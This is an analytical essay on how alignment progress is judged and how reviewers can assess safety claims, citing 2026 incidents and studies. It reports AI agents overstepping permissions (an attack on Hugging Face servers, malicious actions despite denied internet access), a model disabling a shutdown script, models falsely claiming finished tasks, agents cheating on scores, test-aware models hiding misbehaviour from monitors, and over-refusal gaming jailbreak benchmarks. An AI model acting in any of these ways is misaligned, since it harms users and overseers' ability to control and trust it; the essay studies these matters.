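Garriga-Alonso expects AI to take 5 to 20 years to pass through the range of human ability. Leike, also an optimist, is less sure. AI systems have begun to automate AI research, and he warns that this may speed up progress so much that little time is left to work out how to align a superintelligence.

In 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor GPT-6 Astra less than two months apart, according to *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* (2026). Between the two releases, after the Hugging Face incident described below, the company paused certain training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says it used the pause to harden its infrastructure and strengthen alignment training. Two weeks is enough time to repair a known fault but hardly enough for the deep study of generalisation that Carlsmith has in mind.

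Developers can also choose to take longer. On 20 September a research model in training gained limited internet access that OpenAI had meant to block. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, the Chinese outlet IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had promised to "withhold scaling" if its ability to monitor alignment fell below a certain level, though Transformer complained that he did not say which level. Pachocki (2026) also called for international coordination in *An Alien Mind*.

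Whether there is time therefore depends partly on companies and governments. Transformer reports that Greenblatt believes political will for international coordination, with heavy investment in safety, could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. An expert reviewing a technique cannot certify that its developer will wait long enough to learn from its failures.

### Researchers who changed their minds

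In the best-known cases before the summer of 2026, researchers who changed their minds became more optimistic. Garriga-Alonso left his safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. Dalrymple's research had assumed that people cannot trust powerful AI and must contain it. His estimate of the probability of catastrophe fell from between 70% and 80% in 2022 to under 5%, according to *Alignment with Awakening*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast recorded before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

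For years, Dalrymple asked whether each new model was becoming wise, and in 2025 he began to think that some were. He calls his evidence so empirical that he "can't even transfer" it, and he warns others against changing their views because of his conviction. An AI model wrote the episode's introduction, which includes an admission that his thesis flattered the model.

Leike became more optimistic over the same period because of audit scores, which another team with access to the models could recompute. A regulator could examine his reasons and reject them, but it would have no way to check Dalrymple's, even if he is right.

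### The evidence of 2026

In July 2026, during testing, hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then used the incident as the basis for a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra 0%, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour.

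OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, alongside these gains, Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, and the model is less likely to write down anything incriminating. OpenAI notes that this finding comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. But Astra also has less need to write out its reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the model could solve, without written reasoning, mathematics problems that take an expert about half an hour.

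Garriga-Alonso's essay predates these developments. The fall from 48% to 0% is what one would expect from his argument, because a model failed in public, its developer studied the failure, and the next model didn't repeat it. But the loss of readable reasoning weakens his case. He conceded in the essay that the models' weakness could almost explain their good behaviour, except that their chains of thought were visible and "by and large honest".

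Greenblatt, who helped investigate the incident, did not find the zeros encouraging. Transformer reports that they looked to him like "whack-a-mole", with OpenAI covering up particular problems and leaving the drives behind them in place. One way to check this is to see how far the improvement extends beyond the test that resembles the incident. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* made this comparison and found that Astra misbehaved two to three times less often than Sol in more realistic work settings. In the coding simulation, flags for minor misbehaviour hardly changed.

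*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that this pattern is hard to explain unless training fixed specific misbehaviors one at a time. A general improvement could also produce it, if the training removed blatant violations first and left the borderline ones. Serious flags on ordinary coding tasks also fell by half, so some of the improvement did carry over. The AI Security Institute's simulation is more troubling. When it was unclear whether Astra was allowed to use the internet, the model took malicious actions, including attacks on providers of open-source software, up to 12% of the time, the article reports. In some cases it did so even after being explicitly denied internet access, according to Transformer. The Institute cautions that Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, so it might behave better in a real one. But in earlier incidents, models from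 other developers mistook parts of a real environment for a simulation and then exceeded their permissions.

Astra's awareness that it may be in a test also makes its good scores weaker evidence of alignment. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". OpenAI also lists this awareness as a limit on what its results show about generalisation. Hubinger had predicted that models would get better at recognising evaluations and that misaligned models would get better at hiding. Low misbehaviour scores and thin reasoning can neither confirm nor rule out the second prediction. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx told Axios that losing sight of models' reasoning was "an even bigger deal than Hugging Face" (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026).

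If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the attack and the improved scores are both limited evidence, because they come from systems too weak to show what happens after the turn.

The next version of the model is the most direct evidence on whether fixes carry over. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI had measured this type of fault at 0% in Astra a few weeks earlier. Although OpenAI found the fault before release, as Garriga-Alonso's argument requires, the tests would have found much less of it if the fix had carried over as he expects.

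OpenAI's later statements are closer to Leike's position than its launch claims were. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" during research, and so relies heavily on containment. CNA reported in *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* that in October OpenAI revised the document describing how its models should behave, partly to help them apply human values in unfamiliar situations, and admitted that current models do not fully reflect the document.

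### What a reviewer can approve

The three views lead to different expectations about future models. Garriga-Alonso has listed developments that would count against his view, and the entries for the other two views follow from their arguments.

| | Expects | Would have to reconsider if |
|---|---|---|
| Garriga-Alonso | Each model can supervise the next, with less and less human effort | Values drift from one model to the next, or a model that seems aligned fakes safety results without leaving a trace |
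| Leike, Hubinger, Greenblatt | Current methods weaken as people lose the ability to check a model's work | The same methods keep working on tasks whose results people cannot check directly, and some independent test confirms it |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Good behaviour may continue for some time, then fail when a system becomes generally capable | A system well beyond human ability remains correctable |

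Researchers can look for some of this evidence now, for example by training model organisms on long-horizon tasks, as Hubinger proposes. But getting the evidence that would change Yudkowsky's and Soares's minds requires building the system they think would kill everyone.

If a model's reasoning is readable and people can check its work, Garriga-Alonso and Hubinger could largely agree on whether a monitor that reads its chain of thought is adequate. But if the developer claims that the monitor will also be adequate for the model after next, a reviewer has to side with one of them.

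The reviewer can avoid this by approving the technique only for the stated model, and only while the conditions it depends on hold. Under that rule, an approval of Sol that relied on readable reasoning would not have covered Astra, even though Astra had better misbehaviour scores.

Yudkowsky and Soares would not accept this arrangement. If the dangerous change can happen while a developer is training the next model, a regulator that approves models one at a time could judge every model correctly and still allow the training run that ends in disaster. The regulator can't stay neutral, because allowing the next run assumes that Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong, at least about that run.

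## What counts as progress

OpenAI presented the fall from 48% to 0% in its permissions test as an improvement in alignment, while Greenblatt saw it as fixing one problem while others keep appearing. They disagreed about what counts as progress, not about the numbers. Alignment researchers use at least four standards for judging progress.

For example, four researchers studying sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes, could all publish their results as progress, though each might think the others had made none. One trains a model until it gives in to a user's mistaken opinion in 10% of test conversations, down from 40%. Another finds the internal activity that makes the model give in, and shows that the model stops giving in when she suppresses it. A mathematician proves that if the training data meet certain conditions, the model's answers cannot depend on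 the user's opinion. A theorist shows that if the people who rate a model's answers can't tell a correct answer from a flattering one, the model won't learn the difference from more ratings, but he doesn't offer a fix.

### Four standards

Post-training teams at AI companies mostly ask whether measured behaviour has improved. This is quick to test, and anyone with access to the model can repeat the test. But the standard ignores why the behaviour changed, so a model can meet it without becoming safer. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. When Anthropic's researchers weakened the model's internal signal that it was in a test, misaligned behaviour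 returned at a rate of about 8%. Leike says blackmail-type behaviour disappeared starting with the same model, so his figure for that behaviour may also partly reflect test recognition.

Researchers who reverse-engineer neural networks judge work by whether it helps people understand why a model behaves as it does. They give credit for an explanation that correctly predicts what will happen when someone intervenes on the model. The behaviour doesn't have to be important, so a complete account of how a model adds two numbers would receive full credit. An explanation can convince people without being true. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) gives the example of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a model's decision. A 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the model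 to random values. In another case, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern vanished on a different dataset.

The "Guaranteed-Safe AI" and "asymptotic guarantees" researchers judge progress by whether someone has proved a guarantee under stated assumptions. A proof can cover situations too numerous to test one by one, but not a system that breaks the assumptions or a harm that the specification leaves out. For example, a proof that a chatbot will never print any of 500 dangerous recipes word for word would not rule out its paraphrasing all of them. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a forum essay, doubts proof-based work for another reason: basically all progress in deep learning has been empirical, and it expects alignment to go the same way. That is a fair argument about how researchers will find methods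 that work, but a weaker one about how they will know that a method has worked, since safety is harder to demonstrate than capability.

Researchers in agent foundations often judge progress by whether a hard problem has become clearer. According to Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, Soares described the work of the research group MIRI in 2015 as guided by the question of what it could not solve even if the challenge were far simpler. By this standard, showing that a popular approach cannot work counts as progress, and it can save other people years. The weakness of this standard is that researchers get little feedback on whether real systems will have the problem they are clarifying. Even a perfect description of the problem might not make any deployed model safer.

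### Automated researchers and ten failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) shows how much researchers can achieve by the behaviour standard. In the study, AI agents tried to fix ten alignment failures, all of which already had public benchmarks.

Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. A monitoring model then checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using benchmark data or copying a stronger model's answers. The agent trained a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), for about half an hour. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agents shared the scores and tried again.

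The score measures how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result the training closed. A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8, for instance, has closed half its gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores for each failure using a geometric mean, so a method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%. They also kept one test for each failure hidden from the agents.

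| Failure | Benchmarks the agents optimised | Hidden test | Gap closed on the benchmarks | Size of the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Pursuing revealed rewards, tampering with marking rubrics | Text adventures that pit reward against ethics | 96% | 2× |
| Deception | Three parts of MASK | DeceptionBench, which uses other incentives to deceive | 82% | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in material the model reads) | Open-Prompt-Injection, Tensor Trust | InjecAgent, in which the model uses tools | 79% | 2× |
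| Jailbreaks (complying with disguised harmful requests) | HarmBench, JailbreakBench | StrongREJECT, which uses another kind of disguise | 67% | 1.8× |
| Social bias | Reference letters, biographies, racial stereotypes | Two-person scenes with new occupations | 60% | 2× |
| Privacy violation | ConfAIde, PrivaCI-Bench, PrivacyLens | PrivaCI-Bench questions on EU data protection law | 57% | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | MACHIAVELLI text games, InstrumentalEval | Other MACHIAVELLI games | 41% | 4.7× |
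| Hallucination (claims a source doesn't support) | RAGTruth, LLM-AggreFact | SummEdits, on the accuracy of summaries | 40% | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | LLM-Uncertainty-Bench, AbstentionBench, a calibration test | Science questions from SciQ | 39% | 2× |
| Sycophancy | SycophancyEval, ELEPHANT | SYCON-Bench, in which the user keeps pushing back | 26% | 2× |

The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues then applied a leading method for each failure to a larger model, up to 4.7 times the size, and the gains on the hidden tests held. They also had an AI auditor invent new scenarios and talk to the trained models for up to five turns, and the models behaved better in almost every comparison.

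The test on larger models is modest evidence about scaling. The researchers trained each larger model afresh with the same recipe. This shows that the recipe works at both sizes, but not that a fix will carry over to a model's successor. The largest of these models had about 14 billion parameters. It also came from a different developer than the smaller model in the comparison where the sizes differed by 4.7 times. Separate week-long runs on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters reduced all ten failures together.

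A preliminary experiment comes closer to the step that Garriga-Alonso's argument relies on, in which one model aligns a slightly more capable one. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 using about 2,400 examples. The trained model scored 65% on an alignment audit, against 72% for the released model. But the agent was optimising for that same audit, so the score is less informative than one from a hidden test would be.

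For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general capability. Starting the agents from a researcher's idea did not improve their results.

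This doesn't show that the agents are better researchers. The humans submitted an idea once and could not revise it after seeing a score, while the agents revised theirs for up to two days. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods all closed 50% of the gap, and each score had a standard error of 5 percentage points, the best would come out at about 63% by luck. Some agents evidently tried to exploit this noise. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a better score.

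### One study, four verdicts

The study is real progress by the behaviour standard, though less than the scores in the table suggest. The best method for deception closed 82% of the gap on its benchmarks. In a three-turn audit scored from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), it improved the model's score from 7.5 to about 5.7, which is 28% of the way to the best possible score. The audit is harsher than the benchmarks because it scores a conversation by its worst moment. But a mid-ranked method did just as well in the audit, so the last stretch of optimisation seems to have improved little besides the benchmark score. Chen and colleagues treat this as an open question because they audited only four methods for each of two failures.

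They also say that the methods largely preserve general capability, but their check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following got worse for all ten winning methods, and for five of them it fell by 9.5 to 12 points.

The study also shows how a method can meet the behaviour standard without making a model safer. When the agents had a single benchmark for prompt injection, they closed 70.9% of the gap on it, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two others. When they had a single jailbreak benchmark, they could score better by making the model refuse more. On HarmBench, methods that the researchers rejected for causing too many refusals closed 80.1% of the gap, against 28.6% for those they accepted. In these experiments, the share of harmless requests that a model would answer fell as low as 6%.

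Someone who wants to understand the models would learn a little from this work. The agents had to explain their reasoning before seeing results, which stopped them from inventing a rationale afterwards. But the experiments tested whether the methods worked, and a method can work for reasons its inventor never thought of. One experiment on sycophancy did identify which part of the method mattered, though not what it changes inside the model. Agents that could only train a model on example answers closed at most 6% of the gap. When they could also train it to match the output probabilities of a version of itself, they closed 18.7%, and with no restrictions they closed 26.4%.

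The study offers no guarantee and doesn't claim to. A typical benchmark has about 200 questions, which lets researchers estimate how a model will do on more questions of the same kind. A guarantee would have to cover situations the benchmark's designers didn't think of.

A theorist who wants hard problems made clearer would object that Chen and colleagues chose failures they could measure and set aside hard-to-supervise tasks such as eliciting latent knowledge. They acknowledge that the agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. The theorist may find it most useful that single benchmarks did not generalise, because that is evidence about what a benchmark score means.

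### When ability raises the safety score

A safety score can also rise just because a model has become more capable. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of chat models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities and the computing power used to train them, and found that many of the benchmarks correlated highly with capability. If three models score 50, 65 and 80 on general knowledge and 52, 66 and 79 on a test of truthfulness, the truthfulness test adds almost no information beyond the knowledge test. A developer could therefore announce a better safety score after training a bigger model, without doing any safety research.

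The improvement in such a case may still be real. A model that knows more may invent fewer facts, which benefits its users whatever the cause. The correlation matters when judging the developer's safety work, because the effects of scale would be mistaken for the effects of that work. As *Safetywashing* points out, a low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark measures safety. A benchmark that scored models at random would show no correlation with capability.

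Researchers have since found ways to measure honesty separately from knowledge. MASK, a 2025 benchmark, counts a model as lying if its answer under pressure contradicts the belief it states when asked neutrally, so a model gets no credit for knowing more. According to a research proposal that Chen and colleagues reproduce, MASK's developers found that honesty does not improve with scale. Chen and colleagues compared the same model before and after training, so its size cannot explain the gains.

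But the 0% score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 involved a different connection between capability and safety scores. Recognising a test is a capability, and a model that has it can get a perfect score on questions that have nothing to do with general knowledge. A developer would have to find out how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, as Anthropic's researchers tried to do.

Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, thinks the distinction between alignment research and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model towards the answers people prefer when comparing them. Alignment researchers did much of the early work on it. OpenAI reported that its raters preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times larger, and it used the technique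 in ChatGPT. The training measurably improved how well the model did what people asked, but Ngo thinks the work also brought many billions of dollars into the race to build more capable AI. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed the technique, argues that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect without it.

Ngo says he is not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, but his example still shows a limit of the behaviour standard. The standard covers only the model being tested, so it misses how the research affects everyone else's models.

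### Does understanding have to pay off?

Interpretability researchers have had the most open argument about standards. The ambitious version of their project aims to reverse-engineer a network completely. In April 2025 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for more work on interpretability and was optimistic about achieving an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Part of the appeal is that understanding could lead to guarantees. The forum post *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* suggests that ambitious interpretability could make people sure that an AI is honestly reporting its beliefs, which no behavioural test can do.

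Hendrycks and Hiscott replied the following month that researchers should assume this won't work. They argue that AI models are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracking individual molecules. A large model's parameters fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can grasp may be only a paragraph long. An explanation that short has to leave things out, starting with the unusual cases that fit no simple rule, and those are often the dangerous ones.

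Hendrycks and Hiscott add that mechanistic interpretability has a poor record. DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of neurons involved in one task in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, but the neurons explained less when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders, the networks that perform sparse dictionary learning, did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study patterns of activity across many neurons and adjust those patterns directly to make a model more honest or harder to attack.

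Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about size counts against explaining a whole model at once. A reviewer who wants to know whether a model is lying needs a much smaller explanation, and Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves look for one inside the model. Their point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because even a small explanation of lying would have to cover rare lies.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, from Stanford, disputes the claim that the field has produced few useful results. Its examples include a 2013 method that led to a state-of-the-art image classifier, and later discoveries that improved language and vision models. These examples show that understanding models can be useful, but most of them are improvements in capability, so they do little to show that it helps with safety.

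In December 2025, Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their team had given up on completely reverse-engineering networks. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and had measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed a network's activity. The accuracy improved, but they could not say what a smaller error meant or how small it needed to be. They learnt more from tasks with a clear outcome. For example, they had predicted that detectors built from the autoencoders' components would hold up better in unfamiliar situations, and this was mostly false.

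They now choose a "proxy task" for each project and try the simplest methods first. They consider a proxy task good if success would make the researcher believe that the larger goal was closer. In one project, they wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even after a request to allow the shutdown. They read its chain of thought and concluded that the model was confused about whether finishing its mathematics problems took priority. When they told it that shutdown came first, it always complied. They explained the behaviour and confirmed the explanation with a prediction, without looking inside the network.

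Pragmatic interpretability still aims at understanding but requires evidence that anyone could check. A proxy task can test understanding directly. In one exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who didn't know the goal tried to find it.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* rejects this combination and says researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric. Nanda and colleagues concede part of the objection. They warn that a lie detector that only catches a model thinking "I should lie now" would do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the Sonnet 4.5 work, finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research. A target would have harmed that project, because if his team had searched for whichever change produced the most misbehaviour,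 they would have learned little from the resulting 8% about how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

Proponents of ambitious interpretability have a different complaint. They can imagine complete understanding changing the whole problem, whereas pragmatic work might only make existing safety strategies somewhat more effective. Nanda and colleagues accept that they can't rule out the ambitious goal, and call it "one bet among several", but they want to judge it by its results on tasks. A project that may need ten more years will look bad by that measure for most of that time, even if it eventually succeeds.

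### Working where the light is

John Wentworth, an alignment theorist, argues more broadly in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that most alignment researchers work on problems where progress is easy instead of the ones that need solving. He compares them to the drunk in the old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there.

Wentworth explains it with two invented newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, learns why it is so hard, realises she is getting nowhere and moves into policy. Bob spends the same months on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. He produces small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. As this repeats, most of the people left in the field end up working on easy problems. Wentworth thinks something similar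 happens at AI companies, where a chief executive who wants to win the race will adopt whichever theory of safety is compatible with racing. He also thinks many researchers notice the hard part of a problem, see no way to begin, turn to something easier and justify the switch afterwards. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical background of a postdoctoral physicist and keeping them mostly apart from the existing field.

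The story of Alice and Bob is plausible, and it doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. But as Wentworth notes, the process it describes would fill the field with easy problems whether or not those were the right ones to work on. The story therefore can't show that the field has gone wrong. For that, he relies on other essays, including Soares's review of how current proposals miss the hard part of alignment.

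A later reviewer on the same forum replied that much of what Wentworth describes is just sensible prioritisation. If solving a hard problem would reduce risk ten times as much as solving an easy one, but a year's work is a hundred times less likely to solve it, the easy problem is the better choice. The reviewer also said Wentworth got checkable facts wrong, including the technical backgrounds of trainees at MATS, a research training programme. Another reviewer found much of the essay insightful, including its account of researchers avoiding hard problems, but doubted that they must tackle one great problem directly, arguing that people with good judgement can do excellent work by following their curiosity.

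The calculation assumes that solving the easy problem reduces the risk at least a little. Wentworth denies this for most current work, because he doesn't think it brings anyone closer to aligning a superintelligence. If the danger comes entirely from a problem that nobody is working on, no number of successes on other problems will reduce it. Whether he is right depends on whether fixes for today's models carry over to much more capable ones, and Garriga-Alonso and Soares disagree about that.

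The automated researchers strengthen the selection Wentworth describes. An agent costs about $4 an hour, while Chen and colleagues paid their human participants $150 an hour, and it can try hundreds of methods on any failure that has a benchmark. This has made Bob's kind of work very cheap, but not Alice's. Chen and colleagues are also concerned that harder failures may appear only when an agent works for days. Each experiment would then take much longer, and alignment could improve more slowly than capability.

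Alice made progress by the theorist's standard, because she now knows why the problem is hard. But a funder who sees no results can't tell her apart from someone who learned nothing in the same months, unless she writes down why her attempts failed in enough detail for others to check.

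## Why checking the work does not settle the dispute

If a researcher writes down why her attempts failed, another researcher can read her notes and look for mistakes. This kind of checking settles many scientific disputes. It helps less with disputes about alignment, because researchers seldom disagree about the steps that are easiest to check.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Rerunning the lie-detecting probe is a crisp task, while deciding what its results mean for alignment is a fuzzy one. This distinction comes from Leike, who treats it as a spectrum. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024), a talk on supervising AI systems, gives another example of a fuzzy task: deciding which of two replies from an AI assistant is less offensive.

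Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to judge. Bowkis and colleagues point out that almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even though it is hard to specify what makes the answer right. A task is hard to supervise only when people systematically misjudge it, as they may when they infer from good honesty scores that a much more capable model would not deceive its developers.

When a task is hard to supervise, agreement among reviewers is weak evidence that they are right. Suppose the true risk that a model is misaligned is 20%. One panel of four reviewers estimates it at 5%, 15%, 25% and 35%. They disagree a lot, but their average is right. A second panel estimates it at 2%, 3%, 3% and 4%. They agree closely, but all four are far too low. A regulator who saw only the estimates would probably trust the second panel more.

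Leike says that "What is good alignment research?" is a hard question with no answer key. He still expects that judging such research will be easier than doing it, much as confirming a bug is easier than finding one. His team at OpenAI tested a version of this idea by training a model to point out bugs in code. The model missed fewer bugs than ordinary ChatGPT. The team then asked people to judge whether code was correct without running it. People who had the model's help did slightly better on average, but the difference was within the margin of error, and Leike called the verdict "a resounding 'maybe'". The researchers could at least check those judgements against test cases, which reviewers of a safety argument don't have.

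### Why mistakes may not show

Bowkis and colleagues discuss a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of alignment research, and each generation helps to show that the next is safe. The plan depends on what they call an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming. They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if none of the agents sabotages the work.

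The estimate depends on judging how far proxy results apply to the model itself. Suppose two reviewers both rerun the probe and get 95%. One thinks it would also catch the released model's lies, while the other thinks that lies a developer has trained into a model are too unlike the lies a model would tell for reasons of its own. Trying the probe on a second model organism that learned to lie in some other way might narrow their disagreement, but that organism is a proxy too. A correctly labelled collection of the released model's own lies would settle the matter, but a developer that could put one together would already have a way to detect the lies.

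In other fields, scientists can tolerate mistaken judgements because later work exposes them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without good evidence, in the luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light. They abandoned the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. Bowkis and colleagues add that a field's credibility can fall as well as rise.

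Researchers might not discover that an alignment assessment was too optimistic until a misaligned model does serious harm. If the assessment was too pessimistic, the developer would hold back a safe model and might never learn that it was safe.

This part of the argument is about systems more capable than today's. Misalignment in today's systems is often easy to catch, and anyone who expects failures to keep showing early, as Garriga-Alonso does, can also expect reviewers to discover many of their own mistakes in time.

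### Human research and AI-written research

A regulator would face many of these problems even if no AI system had contributed to a submission, because human researchers also have to draw conclusions from proxies, rely on the same assumptions and methods as their colleagues, and share biases with the people who review them. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to make most of the important judgements in the early stages of automation, including how well an experiment represents real use and whether the evidence as a whole is sufficient.

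Other parts of the argument apply only, or much more strongly, to AI-written research. People also write to please reviewers, but developers train AI systems directly on human approval. Training removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors are mostly ones they miss. Leike describes a similar effect in a small-scale experiment. When OpenAI researchers trained a model only to get school mathematics problems right, people became worse at telling whether its solutions were correct.

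The researchers also trained the model to write correct solutions that a smaller model would accept, while training a "sneaky" model to get wrong ones accepted. People then judged the solutions faster and more accurately, even with only 45 seconds for each. The training left the first model less capable than it could have been, so a developer may have to give up some performance to get work that people can check.

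AI agents can also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", so the model under test can see that it is being tested. Agents can produce far more work than people have time to read, and agents that share weights and training data may repeat one another's errors. Later systems may justify their methods using concepts that no human reviewer can follow.

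Some of these concerns are about the future, but current models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that in 29% of samples, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible coding task. A reviewer can catch that by running the code. It would be much harder to catch a false claim that a set of experiments covers the situations that matter.

### Three tests that fail together

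A safety assessment usually combines several pieces of evidence, and the combination can mislead even if every piece is sound. Suppose a model is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned before testing, and its developer gives it three tests. An aligned model always passes, and a misaligned model passes each test 10% of the time.

If half of 20,000 such models are misaligned and the tests are independent, 1,000 of the 10,000 misaligned models pass the first test, 100 of those pass the second, and 10 of those pass the third. All 10,000 aligned models also pass all three, so 10 of the 10,010 models that pass are misaligned, or about 0.1%.

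Now suppose there is a 20% chance that an assumption behind all three tests is false, in which case every model would pass. For example, the tests may depend on the model being unable to tell when it is being tested. If it can tell, and behaves well whenever it notices, there will be no lies for the honesty benchmark, the red team or the probe to detect.

On average, the assumption fails for 2,000 of the 10,000 misaligned models, and all of these pass every test. Of the other 8,000, 800 pass the first test, 80 of those also pass the second, and 8 of those also pass the third. In total, 12,008 models pass all three tests, and 2,008 of them, or about 17%, are misaligned.

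Bayes' rule gives the same answer. A misaligned model passes all three tests with probability 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1³ = 0.2008, and an aligned model passes with probability 1. Since the prior odds are even, a model that passes is misaligned with probability 0.2008 / (0.2008 + 1) ≈ 0.167.

Part of the increase from 0.1% to 17% comes from each test being weaker than it looked. Once the assumption can fail, a single test misses a misaligned model 28% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1). Three such tests, if independent, would leave about a 2% chance of misalignment. The rest of the increase, from 2% to 17%, comes from the tests failing together.

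| Tests the model has passed | Misaligned models that pass, out of 10,000 | Chance that a model that passed is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent tests | 10 | 0.1% |
| Three tests that share the assumption | 2,008 | 16.7% |
| Ten tests that share the assumption | 2,000 | 16.7% |
| Three tests that share it, plus one that doesn't and misses half of misaligned models | 1,004 | 9.1% |

Adding seven more tests of the same sort barely changes the risk, while adding one mediocre test that doesn't depend on the assumption nearly halves it. A developer that submits forty evaluations may therefore have given a reviewer little more evidence than one that submits three.

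The 20% is a judgement. A researcher who put the chance that the assumption was false at 2% would calculate a 2% chance of misalignment after three passes, while one who put it at 50% would calculate 33%. They could agree on every test result and all the arithmetic and still disagree about whether to release the model.

Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar case in which ten papers each provide evidence that a model is not scheming. All ten might depend on the same theory, such as the view that a model's behaviour is best understood as that of a character selected in training. If that theory is wrong, all ten could be misleading.

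A reviewer can see that two papers use the same interpretability technique, but may not notice that they share an unstated assumption. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every result that assumed models couldn't do this would suddenly become unreliable at the same time.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing from forecasting and work on safety cases, where researchers have proposed Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that show how the probability of one claim depends on others. These would help with connections that somebody has already noticed. A reviewer could also base the decision on a few key papers, which would be simpler to combine, but the reviewer would then have to trust the person or system that chose them.

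### What experiments and proofs can settle

A year before that paper, Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* gave a more hopeful account of what people can evaluate. It sorts research by how people judge it. In some work, they only check whether a number has improved. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts. In conceptual research, they have no experiment or proof to rely on when they need the answer, so they have to judge by thinking and arguing about the question.

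Carlsmith classifies research as conceptual based on the available checks, not on how original the idea is. Relativity was a huge conceptual breakthrough, but he doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions.

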